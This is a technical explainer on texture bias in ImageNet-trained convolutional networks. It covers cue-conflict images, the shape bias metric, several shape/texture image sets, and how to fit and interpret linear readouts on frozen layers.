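# Reading object shape out of image classifiers that decide by texture

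## Texture bias and the question that readouts answer

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label for the object in it. Through the 2010s the standard kind was the convolutional neural network, and the standard training set was ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes such as "tabby cat" and "Indian elephant". A photograph of a cat contains at least two kinds of evidence about its class: the cat's shape (the contours of its head, ears and legs) and its texture (the fur). In ordinary photographs both indicate the same class, so a network's accuracy on such photographs doesn't show which one determines its labels.

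Researchers therefore made images in which shape and texture disagree. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly labeled these images by texture, a tendency called *texture bias*, while people labeled them by shape. Later studies found that a simple classifier, fitted to the activity of the same networks' internal layers, could often recover the shape that the network's own label had missed.

### The parts of a convolutional network

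A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of numbers (weights) that training adjusts. The layer slides each filter across its input, and at every position it multiplies the patch under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. The sums from one filter form a map, or channel, of where that filter's pattern occurs in the image, so a layer with 64 filters produces 64 channels. A layer's outputs for an image are its activations. Most layers then set negative activations to zero, an operation called ReLU.

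Pooling layers shrink the feature maps by reducing each small window to one value, the largest in max pooling or the mean in average pooling. As the maps shrink, each activation depends on a wider region of the image. Early activations depend on a small patch of edge or surface, while late ones can depend on most of an object.

In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The last such layer is the final classifier, which produces one score per class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

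*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) introduced the network now known as AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers. In PyTorch's version (*Source code for torchvision.models.alexnet*), the first layer has 64 filters of 11 × 11 pixels, and max pooling follows the first, second and fifth convolutional layers. The last pooling step leaves 256 channels on a 6 × 6 grid, or 9,216 numbers. These pass through two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each and then the final classifier. Readout studies call the 9,216 numbers after the last pooling "pool3" and the two layers of 4,096 units "fc6" and "fc7".

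ResNet-50 is deeper and has only one fully connected layer at the end. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built such networks from blocks with shortcuts, which carry a block's input past its convolutions so that the block only has to learn what to add. The last block of ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 channels on a 7 × 7 grid. The network averages each channel over the 49 positions, and the fully connected layer turns the 2,048 averages into 1,000 scores. *Pre-pool* activations are those before this averaging, and *post-pool* activations are those after it. Averaging discards where on the grid each activation occurred. One would expect this to lose more information about shape than about texture, since a shape is an arrangement of parts and a texture looks much the same wherever one samples it.

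### The cue-conflict experiment

The older view was that these networks assemble edges into parts and parts into whole objects. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this "shape hypothesis" with a "texture hypothesis", that the networks rely mostly on local surface patterns. The texture hypothesis already had some support from BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 whose activations depend only on small patches. Even with patches of 9 × 9 pixels, a BagNet has the correct class among its five highest scores for 70.0% of ImageNet images, against 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

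To test whether the networks relied on texture, Geirhos and colleagues removed it by turning photographs of objects into black silhouettes and line drawings. The networks' accuracy fell well below that of people. But the networks had not been trained on silhouettes, so the drop might have been due to unfamiliar images rather than missing texture. The researchers needed images that looked natural but had the shape of one class and the texture of another.

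To build the combined images, they collected 160 pictures of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as airplane, bear and clock. They also collected 48 texture images, three per category. The animal textures were typically patches of skin or fur. Bottles have no distinctive surface, so they used pictures of many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four networks under test labelled correctly, because a network's response to a combined image would be uninterpretable if it couldn't label the texture on its own.

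They then merged the pictures by style transfer, which adjusts an image until its activations in a trained network match those of one picture (the content) while certain statistics of the activations match those of another (the style). Five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairs of categories gave 1,280 cue-conflict images. Geirhos and colleagues left the 80 images that pair a category with itself out of the bias analysis.

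Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The experimenters mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes onto the same 16 categories. When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

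In control experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, ten other people told to go by shape answered almost exactly as the first group had, and ten more told to go by texture still showed a substantial shape bias. The networks' texture bias was weaker when the experimenters made conflict images by filling an object's silhouette with another object's texture. The AlexNet figure has not held up. It came from a model in an older software library, Caffe, and PyTorch versions of AlexNet score about 25% to 27%. ResNet-50 stays at 22.1%.

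### Stylized-ImageNet

To find out whether the texture bias came from the architecture or the training images, Geirhos and colleagues made a second training set, *Stylized-ImageNet*. They passed every ImageNet photograph once through a fast style-transfer method, which gave it the style of a painting drawn at random from a large collection. A lemur keeps its outline but takes on the painting's brushwork, which carries no information about the class. They chose a different transfer method from the one used to make the test images, so that a retrained network could not score well just by adapting to one method's quirks.

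Relying on small patches worked poorly on the new set. The BagNet with 9 × 9 patches, trained and tested on stylized images, reached only 10.0% top-5 accuracy (the correct class among the five highest scores), while ResNet-50 reached 79.0%.

After stylized training, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 22% to 81%. Its top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, though a network trained on both sets and then again on ImageNet alone reached 76.7%. The starting weights matter when interpreting the 81%. According to the appendix, the stylized training started from weights already trained on ImageNet, because this worked better than starting from scratch.

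### Shape match, texture match and shape bias

The percentages above are ratios, and it helps to have the two counts behind them. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, report both. They give a network the full cue-conflict image, add up its probabilities over the ImageNet classes that belong to each of the 16 categories, and compare the network's choice of category with the image's two labels. *Shape match* is the percentage of images for which the choice is the shape label. *Texture match* is the percentage for which it is the texture label. Then

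$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape match}}{\text{shape match} + \text{texture match}}$$

A network above 50% is shape-biased, and one below 50% is texture-biased.

Take a ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues trained on central crops of the photographs instead of the usual random crops. Its shape match was 15.7% and its texture match 44.9%, so its shape bias is 15.7 / (15.7 + 44.9) = 15.7 / 60.6, or 25.9%. The formula drops the other 39.4% of images, for which the network chose some third category. Out of 1,200 images, that makes roughly 188 shape answers, 539 texture answers and 473 answers that were neither. (A second centre-crop ResNet-50 in the same paper, from different training code, has a shape bias of 28.4%. A gap of two or three points between networks is therefore weak evidence of anything.)

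Because shape bias is a ratio, it can rise without any improvement on shape. Hermann and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one that had learned its features by predicting how far an image had been rotated. Shape bias was 21.9% for the ordinary network and 32.3% for the rotation network, but shape match hardly differed (13.5% and 14.2%). Nearly all of the gain came from the rotation network's lower texture match, which was 29.8% compared with 48.2% for the ordinary network.

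A shape bias is hard to interpret without the shape and texture match rates it was calculated from. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that match rates of 8% and 2% give the same ratio as 80% and 20%. They also find fault with the images.

### Why the output can't settle what the layers encode

Shape match, texture match and shape bias all come from the network's final label, so they can't show why a network classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Its early layers may have lost the cat's outline, leaving later layers unable to use it. Or the outline may still be present in the activations, but the final classifier gives it too little weight relative to the skin texture.

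It's easy to see how a layer could carry information that never reaches the label. The final classifier of ResNet-50 computes

$$z = Wh + b$$

where $h$ is the list of 2,048 post-pool activations, $z$ is the list of 1,000 scores, $b$ is a list of constants, and $W$ is a table of weights with 1,000 rows and 2,048 columns. A table of that size has a null space of at least 2,048 − 1,000 = 1,048 dimensions. In other words, there are at least 1,048 independent directions in which $h$ can change without moving any score at all. Activations could differ along those directions in a way that perfectly separates cat shapes from clock shapes, and the network's labels would not depend on it. Real cases are probably less extreme: shape moves the scores a little, and texture moves them more.

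The architecture doesn't prevent a network from learning shape. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on conflict images with the shape label as the target, and both learned the task. So ImageNet training could leave shape information in the layers, but finding out whether it does requires measuring the layers themselves.

The usual tool for measuring shape information inside a trained network is a *linear readout*, also called a linear probe. Researchers freeze the network's weights, run cue-conflict images through it and record the activations of one layer. They then train a new linear classifier (multinomial logistic regression, which applies softmax to a set of weighted sums) to predict each image's shape label from those activations, and repeat the procedure with texture labels for comparison. The *decodability* of shape or texture at that layer is the classifier's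 accuracy on held-out images. With 16 categories, guessing gives 1/16, or 6.25%. If the shape readout does far better than that, the layer contains shape information that weighted sums can extract, whatever label the network itself produces. The readout is linear because a more powerful classifier might compute shape from other information in the activations, and its success would then reflect the classifier more than the layer. Hermann and colleagues fitted readouts to the 25.9% ResNet-50 from the worked example and recovered shape at well above chance.

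### Encoded, learned, used

The summary "the network knows the shape after all" combines three claims about such a result, and each needs its own evidence.

- *Shape is encoded* in a layer if a readout on that layer recovers the shape labels of held-out images better than chance. This is a claim about one layer's activations and implies nothing about the network's labels.
- *Shape was learned* if training is responsible for the encoding. Above-chance decodability does not establish this. An untrained network, with random weights, still computes its activations from the image, and two images of the same outline have pixels in common. A readout can therefore succeed on a network that has learned nothing. The relevant evidence is a margin over an untrained network of the same architecture.
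- *Shape is used* if the network's labels depend on it, so that altering the shape information would alter the labels. A readout can't show this by itself, because it is an addition by the experimenter and plays no part in producing the network's label.

Stylized training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, which is good evidence that its labels depend more on shape than before. Geirhos and colleagues go further and describe the network as having learned a "shape-based representation". That may be right, but the network started from ImageNet weights. Stylized training might have built new shape features, or it might have given more weight to shape information already present after ImageNet training. Either change would raise the shape bias. Comparing readouts from the network before and after stylized training could help distinguish between them.

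Since 2025 researchers have also disputed the finding of texture bias itself. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) blurred or scrambled ordinary photographs and concluded that the networks rely mainly on local shape. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared blurring and distortion at matched levels of damage and again concluded in favor of texture. Both groups measured how accurately the networks label altered images, which is evidence about which cue the networks use but doesn't settle what their layers encode. Jiang and colleagues note that shape may remain in a network's intermediate layers even when texture determines its label.

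## Choosing images with separate shape and texture labels

If every image labeled "cat" shows fur, a linear readout can predict the label from the fur, so its accuracy is no evidence that the layer encodes the outline of a cat. Readout studies therefore use images with separate labels for shape and texture, and pair every shape with many textures so that the texture hardly helps predict the shape.

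"Shape" means different things in different image sets. It can be the contours of an airplane, a large letter F, or just the class of a photograph, so "shape is decodable from this layer" is a different claim for each set. Hermann and colleagues used the cue-conflict images, Navon letters and ImageNet-C. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) added a synthetic set, Trifeature. Kim and colleagues published a fifth, REFINED-BIAS, in March 2026.

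| Image set | Shape label | Texture label | Images | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict | 16 object categories | the same 16 categories, as surfaces | 1,200 | 6.25% |
| Navon letters | a large letter | the small letter that fills it | 3,250 | 3.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 19 ImageNet classes | 19 kinds of image corruption | 90,250 | 5.3% |
| Trifeature | 10 geometric shapes | 10 patterns (plus 10 colours as a third label) | 100,000 | 10%, or 14.3% when only 7 values are in use |
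| REFINED-BIAS | 10 object classes, as contour drawings | 10 other classes, as rearranged patches | 6,000 | 10% within each group |

### The cue-conflict set

Geirhos and colleagues define an object's shape as the contours that describe its three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette, such as the edge of a car door. They define texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. Many bottles side by side therefore count as texture, so an image with "bottle texture" can contain many small bottle outlines.

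Each shape category occurs with each of the other 15 texture categories in five images, so every shape label and every texture label covers 75 images. Because same-category pairs are left out, a readout that recovered only the texture could rule out one shape. That would raise its shape accuracy from 6.25% (1/16) to 6.7% (1/15), which is too small a difference to matter.

The small number of source pictures matters more. The 75 images of a shape category come from ten photographs, each used 7.5 times on average, and the 75 images of a texture category come from three pictures, each used 25 times on average. A readout could learn to recognize the individual pictures, so it has to be tested on images made from source pictures it did not see during fitting. Holding out one of the three texture pictures leaves two to learn from. If the readout then does poorly on texture, the layer may lack texture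 information, or two pictures of clocks crowded together may be too few for the readout to generalize to a third.

### Flaws in the cue-conflict images

People are bad at naming the textures in this set. Hermann and colleagues reanalysed the answers of participants whom Geirhos and colleagues had told to classify by texture, and found that they picked the texture category only 14.2% of the time, when guessing would give 6.25%.

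One might conclude that the texture labels are close to meaningless, but I think that goes too far.

The same laboratory's participants recognised almost all of the texture pictures when they saw them alone, so the difficulty arises when style transfer merges texture with a competing shape. The procedure also matters. Kim and colleagues showed 22 people sample pictures of each class beforehand and asked them for both labels of each cue-conflict image. These people named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42%. Hermann and colleagues' readouts did better on texture than either group of people, so the images do contain information about the texture label, though it is less clear whether a person would call that information texture.

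The way Geirhos and colleagues made the images is another problem. Style transfer relies on the features of a network trained on ImageNet, so, as Hermann and colleagues point out, the images are not independent of the networks under test. This could distort a readout study's results for both texture and shape. The "texture" in these images consists of statistics that such a network computes, so it may be unusually easy to read out from a similar network. The shape that survives the transfer is also the kind that such a network's activations carry, so we should expect a readout on a related network to find some of it.

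Kim and colleagues tested what kind of information the transferred "shape" contains. They ranked classes by how accurately networks recognised them in cue-conflict images, and compared this ranking with those for silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the shape label correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes. Accuracy on the texture label also correlated with the two shape measures, which suggests that some shape leaks into the texture. So a readout that recovers the shape label of a cue-conflict image may rely more on local contours than on the overall outline.

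Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to the original experiment, and two of them also apply to readouts. The transferred texture includes colour and pieces of contour, so a "texture" readout may partly be a colour readout. The texture also covers the background. ResNet-50's final averaging gives every position equal weight, so a texture that fills the frame has an advantage over an object that occupies part of it. The third objection concerns only the human results. Participants answered by clicking on icons that resembled silhouettes, which may have nudged them toward shape.

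Style transfer also doesn't control how strongly each cue comes through. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a keyboard with elephant texture is no longer recognisable as a keyboard. Hermann and colleagues therefore warn against directly comparing shape and texture accuracy on this set, since nobody knows how well an ideal classifier could recover either label.

The filled silhouettes that Geirhos and colleagues made as a control avoid some of these problems, because they can be made without a network and keep the texture off the background. But filling a silhouette removes every contour inside the outline. Geirhos and colleagues also found the results harder to interpret, because these images don't separate shape from texture cleanly.

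### Navon letters

In the 1970s the psychologist David Navon studied how people process large and small patterns by showing them a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Hermann and colleagues took the large letter as the shape and the small one as the texture. They rendered each pair of letters at five positions, left out pairs of identical letters, and rotated each image by up to 45 degrees in either direction. This makes 26 × 25 × 5 = 3,250 images, with a chance level of 1/26.

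Both labels in the Navon letter set come from the same alphabet and differ only in scale. The best possible error rate is known and is the same for both labels, so a difference in accuracy between shape and texture is easier to interpret than it is for the cue-conflict images. When Hermann and colleagues trained networks on Navon letters from scratch, AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet also learned it with fewer images and less training time.

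Hermann and Lampinen rotated the large and small letters independently, so that the tilt of one no longer predicted the tilt of the other. They also held out three letters of the non-target kind to test generalization, which left 23 classes and a chance level of 4.3%.

The small letters in Navon images are themselves shapes, so the shape and texture labels distinguish large-scale from small-scale structure. The set has no textures like fur or elephant skin. Navon images are also very unlike photographs, so a readout that fails on them after ImageNet training might fail because of that difference.

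### ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet photographs degraded with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. Hermann and colleagues treated the type of corruption as the texture and the ImageNet class as the shape. The full collection has 19 corruptions at five strengths and 1,000 classes with 50 pictures each. To balance the labels, they drew 19 classes, which gives 19 × 19 × 5 × 50 = 90,250 images, and repeated the draw to make five versions. Chance accuracy is 1/19, or 5.3%.

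The images in this set are closer to ordinary photographs than Navon letters are, and there are far more of them than in the cue-conflict set. But the "shape" label doesn't isolate shape. A photograph of a cat under light fog still shows the cat's fur, so a classifier can find the class from texture. Success on this label shows that a network can identify objects despite corruption, but it is little evidence that the network uses their outlines. Hermann and colleagues also concede that, of their three sets, this one's texture label is furthest from what people usually mean by texture.

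The set is also a poor choice for readouts on an ImageNet-trained network. Its "shape" classes are the classes the network learned to predict, so a readout would mostly recover the network's training labels.

### Trifeature

Hermann and Lampinen generated the 100,000 images of Trifeature by program. Each image combines one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and each combination has 100 versions. The program fits each shape within a 128 × 128 pixel square, rotates it by up to 45 degrees and places it at a random position in a 224 × 224 image. It rotates the texture separately. A 10 × 10 pixel patch is enough to distinguish any two textures, so texture is local by design.

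Trifeature separates colour from texture, which style transfer cannot do. It also lets the experimenter choose how strongly two features are correlated. In one of Hermann and Lampinen's examples, half of all triangles are red and the rest are randomly assigned one of the other colours. By raising that share, they could make a second feature agree with the label occasionally, usually or always. No collection of photographs allows this, because nobody knows how strongly shape and texture are correlated across ImageNet.

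The basic experiments used sets in which the three features were unrelated, with 3,430 training images and 3,570 validation images. Holding out three values of each feature left seven classes for each, so chance accuracy was 14.3%.

The drawback of this control is that the objects are plain geometric figures. A network that encodes triangles and trapezoids might not encode the shape of a bear. A small patch may also be enough to narrow down the shape, since a corner rules out a circle. Hermann and Lampinen used Trifeature on networks trained on Trifeature tasks, so the test images resembled the training images. Their findings concern how networks select among features in general, and applying them to networks trained on photographs requires a further argument.

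### Does the shape label need more than small patches?

A shape label is only useful if a classifier can't infer it from scattered fragments. For instance, a classifier might recognise a bicycle from a few spokes, and then it could identify "bicycle shape" from local features, just as it can identify elephant skin.

Hermann and colleagues tested whether classifying shape requires global features by training BagNet-17 directly on the shape and texture labels of the cue-conflict and Navon sets. BagNet-17 classifies an image from patches of 17 × 17 pixels, each about 0.6% of a 224 × 224 image, and ignores where in the image they lie. On both sets it learned shape less well than texture, and they concluded that classifying shape does require global features.

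BagNet-17 did worse on shape than on texture, which shows that small patches carry less information about the shape label than about the texture label, though they may still carry some. On Navon letters, AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned shape at least as well as texture, so the disadvantage on shape disappears there once a network can relate distant parts of the image. It's reasonable to treat the shape label as mostly dependent on structure larger than 17 pixels. That structure need not be the whole outline, since a wing or a wheel is also larger than 17 pixels.

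Kim and colleagues' results for REFINED-BIAS support the same conclusion. They gave ImageNet-trained networks contour drawings and scored each network by the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct class in the network's ordering of all its classes. A score of 1 means the correct class always came first. BagNets with patches of 9, 17 and 33 pixels scored 0.05, 0.10 and 0.24 on shape, compared with 0.56 for ResNet-50. On texture, the BagNets scored between 0.72 and 0.80, above ResNet-50's 0.57. Unlike Hermann and colleagues, they did not train the BagNets on the test images, so unfamiliarity with line drawings may explain part of the low shape scores.

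### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS because they considered the cue-conflict images unreliable. Their images contain one cue at a time instead of merging two pictures. They define texture as a pattern that repeats within patches of different sizes, and shape as geometric structure that does not repeat, whether it is the outline or a distinctive part. An iPod and a comic book, for example, have similar rectangular outlines but different parts.

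The researchers picked ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clock and hourglass, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral. They collected 300 images for each class, ten from ImageNet and the rest from the web. To make a shape image, they isolated the object, blurred its interior and drew the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they cut patches from inside the object, away from its boundary, and rearranged them.

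Sixty-six people then classified the new images, and the 22 people mentioned above labelled the cue-conflict images. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| | Agreement (kappa) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| REFINED-BIAS, shape | 0.98 | 99% |
| REFINED-BIAS, texture | 0.80 | 87% |
| Cue-conflict, shape | 0.73 | 78% |
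| Cue-conflict, texture | 0.29 | 42% |

The gap is large, though not all of it is due to cleaner images. Kim and colleagues chose classes that are distinctive, whereas the cue-conflict categories include boats and cars, whose plain metal surfaces would be hard to name in any rendering. The cue-conflict participants also had a harder task because they had to find two labels in each image. Many participants came from the researchers' laboratory and its acquaintances. Still, a kappa of 0.29 is low enough that these differences probably don't fully account for it.

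REFINED-BIAS cannot simply replace the cue-conflict set in readout studies, because each image has either a shape label or a texture label, and the shape classes differ from the texture classes. A readout fitted to its contour drawings would test whether a layer encodes shape when there is no competing texture cue. But the finding to explain is that networks label by texture when both cues are present, and testing whether their layers still encode shape in that case requires images that contain both.

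REFINED-BIAS gives reason to trust the texture half of a comparison less. If people cannot agree on the texture of an image, then a finding that texture is more decodable than shape at some layer describes the style-transfer statistics and may not extend to texture as people see it. The shape half is more reliable, since people named the shape correctly in 78% of the cue-conflict images. Kim and colleagues also object that the cue-conflict benchmark reports a ratio and restricts the network's choice of labels. These two objections do not affect readouts, because a readout has its own set of labels and a separate accuracy for each cue.

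Kim and colleagues acknowledge that contour drawings may miss three-dimensional form and that removing every trace of shape from a texture remains unsolved.

### Criteria for choosing a set

No existing set is good at everything, so the choice depends on the claim that the readout is meant to support. These are the considerations that matter most:

1. The shape label should require the kind of shape that the claim is about. For a claim about whole outlines, training a patch-limited network such as BagNet-17 on the same labels is a cheap check, and it's worth repeating with larger patches. Readouts that recover the outline itself need different material, such as a stylized version of the PASCAL VOC photographs.
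2. Every shape should occur with many textures. If colour could also give a label away, it should vary independently, as it does in Trifeature.
3. Each class needs enough source pictures for a fair test on unseen ones. Ten per shape is tolerable, and three per texture is thin.
4. People should be able to name both labels. Their accuracy isn't a ceiling for the readout, but it does indicate whether "shape" and "texture" are the right words for what the labels capture.
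5. The experimenter should measure what the image-making step removes. Burgert and colleagues did this for their own manipulations on 800 ImageNet photographs. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but spares strong edges, kept 80% of their shape measure and 52% of their texture measure, while Gaussian blur kept 66% and 35%.
6. The images should resemble what the frozen network saw in training. That favours the cue-conflict set for ImageNet-trained networks, and Navon letters or Trifeature for networks trained on those images.
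7. A result should hold on more than one set. Hermann and colleagues trained networks from scratch on three sets, in the hope of diluting the quirks of each, but they fitted their readouts on frozen ImageNet networks to the cue-conflict images alone. Their decodability figures for those networks therefore inherit the flaws of that one set.

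## Fitting a linear readout to a frozen network

To fit a linear readout, the experimenter freezes the network, stores one layer's activations for every image and sets some images aside. The experimenter then trains a softmax regression to predict the labels of the remaining images from their activations, tunes its settings, mainly the learning rate and the strength of the weight penalty, and scores the readout on the images set aside. Most difficulties arise because a layer has thousands of activations per image and the cue-conflict set has only 1,200 images.

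### The origin of the method

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image network. They called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers, because a probe measures something at one point in the network without affecting it.

Alain and Bengio found that linear probes became more accurate with depth. On ResNet-50, a probe on the raw pixels mislabeled 99% of ImageNet validation images, while a probe on the last block mislabeled 31%. The later layers can't contain information about the image that the earlier ones lacked, because each layer computes its output from the layer before it. Alain and Bengio's explanation is that the network discards information while putting the rest into a form that a linear classifier can use. They illustrate this with a photograph of a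 lion and a printout of the same file as hexadecimal digits. The printout contains at least as much information, but nobody could quickly recognize the lion from it.

The pixels of a cue-conflict image already contain all the shape information available to any layer. A linear readout therefore measures how much of that information a weighted sum of a layer's activations can extract, not whether the information exists.

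Alain and Bengio trained probes to predict the classes that the network had learned, but they pointed out that a probe could predict any other set of labels. Shape readouts rely on this to learn 16 shape categories from a network trained only on the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

### Freezing and storing

A frozen network has to be in evaluation mode as well as have fixed weights, or an image's activations would vary from one run to the next. In training mode, the dropout before the first two fully connected layers of PyTorch's AlexNet sets random activations to zero, and ResNet-50's batch normalization rescales activations using the other images in the batch.

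The network's weights stay fixed while the readout is trained, so each image needs to pass through the network only once. ResNet-50's pre-pool layer has 100,352 activations per image, and storing them for 1,200 images takes about half a gigabyte.

The image files also need checking, because the copy of the cue-conflict set that TensorFlow distributes still includes the 80 images whose shape and texture belong to the same category. A readout could predict their shape labels from texture.

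### The model and the loss

Let $h$ be the list of $d$ stored activations for an image. The readout has a list of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each of the 16 categories, and the probability it assigns to category $k$ is

$$p(k \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{16} \exp(w_j \cdot h + b_j)}$$

Fitting means finding the weights and constants that minimize

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid h_i) \; + \; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

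where $n$ is the number of training images and $y_i$ is the label of image $i$. The first term is the cross-entropy. An image costs nothing if the readout gives its correct category a probability of 1, and it costs $\log 16 \approx 2.77$ if the readout spreads its probability evenly. The second term is the weight penalty. It makes large weights expensive, and $\lambda$ sets how expensive.

This loss is convex, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, which Alain and Bengio list as an advantage of linear probes. With $\lambda > 0$, setting the derivative with respect to $w_k$ to zero gives a formula for the best weights:

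$$w_k = \frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\mathbf{1}[y_i = k] - p(k \mid h_i)\big)\, h_i$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[y_i = k]$ is 1 if image $i$ belongs to category $k$ and 0 otherwise. The weights for "cat" are therefore a sum of the training images' activations, with cat images counted positively and all others negatively. A new image gets a high cat score when its activations resemble those of the cat images in training. The readout will do especially well on a new image made from the same photograph as some of its training images.

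Hermann and colleagues minimized the loss with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. They used batches of 64 images and 90 epochs (passes through the training images). For each combination of layer and label type, they first looked for a learning rate that optimized the readout well, then searched over weight decay, the usual name for the penalty when an optimizer applies it at each step. They repeated this on five splits of the data and averaged the results.

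Searching for the penalty separately for each layer is sensible because layers differ in the number and scale of their activations. A penalty that suits 2,048 activations may be far too weak or too strong for 100,352. Hermann and Lampinen also searched over six learning rates from 0.000001 to 1 and six weight decays from 0 to 0.1, and trained each readout for 250 epochs.

### More activations than images

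Hermann and colleagues had about 716 training images in each split. Every layer they studied has more activations than that. These are the five layers in their main comparison:

| Layer | Activations per image | Weights in a 16-way readout | Activations ÷ training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet pool3 | 9,216 | 147,456 | 12.9 |
| AlexNet fc6 and fc7 | 4,096 each | 65,536 each | 5.7 |
| ResNet-50 pre-pool | 100,352 (7 × 7 × 2,048) | 1,605,632 | 140 |
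| ResNet-50 post-pool | 2,048 | 32,768 | 2.9 |

With these sizes, a readout can label its training images perfectly whatever the layer encodes. To see why, stack the 716 lists of activations as the rows of a matrix $H$. When there are more columns than rows, the rows are normally linearly independent, and then the equation $Hw = t$ has a solution for *every* list of targets $t$, namely

$$w = H^\top (H H^\top)^{-1} t$$

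For each category $k$, let $t$ be 1 for the training images in that category and 0 for the rest. The resulting 16 weight lists give every training image its highest score on its own label. This doesn't depend on what the labels mean, so it holds equally for shape, texture or random labels. So 100% training accuracy is not evidence that the layer encodes shape.

Convexity also guarantees less when a readout perfectly separates the training images, because multiplying all its weights by ten then lowers the cross-entropy further. With $\lambda = 0$ the loss has no minimum, so the result depends on the learning rate and on when the experimenter stops training. The penalty and the number of epochs therefore affect the measurement.

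Alain and Bengio warned that probe measurements become meaningless when a probe overfits its features. To reduce the number of features, they suggested using a random subset of the activations, projecting them to fewer dimensions, or averaging each channel over image positions. On ResNet-50 they averaged, which cuts the last block from 100,352 activations to 2,048. Hermann and colleagues could not average at the pre-pool layer because they wanted to know what the averaging destroys.

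In ResNet-50, post-pool activations are averages of pre-pool activations over 49 positions. Any post-pool readout therefore has an exact pre-pool equivalent, which you get by dividing each weight by 49 and copying it to all 49 positions. With unlimited images, the best pre-pool readout is at least as accurate as the best post-pool readout. With 716 images it might do worse, since it has 49 times as many weights to estimate. Overfitting should hurt the pre-pool readout more, so it is a poor explanation for a drop in accuracy from pre-pool to post-pool, but it might fully explain a rise.

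No such relation holds between AlexNet's pool3 and fc6. A ReLU lies between them, so fc6 could make shape easier or harder to extract with a weighted sum.

### Which source pictures the readout has already seen

A readout can learn to recognize individual source pictures, so its test results depend heavily on which of the ten photographs per shape and three pictures per texture the experimenter holds out.

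Hermann and colleagues write that each split held out "a single shape exemplar and a single texture exemplar", that no category was entirely missing from training, and that they used the same splits for both labels. The validation set contained 483 images on average, or 40.3%. They don't state exactly which images went into it, so what follows is an inference from their counts.

Holding out one photograph and one texture picture in total would remove only about 32 images. Holding out one of each *per category* fits much better, provided that the validation set contains every image with either a held-out photograph or a held-out texture picture. The expected share is then

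$$\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{3} - \frac{1}{30} = \frac{12}{30} = 40\%$$

or 480 images, which is very close to 483. The remaining 720 are close to the 716 training images that the paper gives. A validation set in which both source pictures were new would have only about 40 images.

If this reading is right, an average validation set looks like this:

| Shape photograph | Texture picture | Images |
|---|---|---|
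| seen in training | new | 360 |
| new | seen in training | 80 |
| new | new | 40 |

Three quarters of the shape test images (360 of 480) use photographs from the readout's training set, rendered with a different texture. Each of those photographs appears in about five training images. The texture test is much harder because five sixths of its images (400 of 480) use texture pictures that are not in the training set.

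The seen photographs still test whether the readout can recognize the same bicycle under an unfamiliar texture, which requires information about the bicycle that persists when the texture changes. But recognizing a photograph of a bicycle again is easier than recognizing a different bicycle. Hermann and colleagues describe the shape task as generalizing across exemplars, and only about a quarter of the test images seem to require that.

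This could distort the comparison between shape and texture considerably. Imagine a layer that encodes the two equally well, so that a readout for either label gets 90% of images right when it has seen the source picture and 50% when it hasn't. The measured accuracies would be

$$\text{shape: } 0.75 \times 90 + 0.25 \times 50 = 80\%$$

$$\text{texture: } \tfrac{1}{6} \times 90 + \tfrac{5}{6} \times 50 \approx 57\%$$

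The split alone would produce a 23-point gap in favor of shape. The 90% and 50% are invented, but such a split could easily produce the 12-point lead that Hermann and colleagues report for shape in AlexNet's convolutional layers. The texture lead they found at ResNet-50's pre-pool layer is more trustworthy, because the test was harder for texture.

Comparing layers on the same label is safer, because the test images are the same for every layer. It can still mislead, though. A later layer might lose the details that identify a particular photograph but keep what all bicycles have in common, and its shape score would fall anyway.

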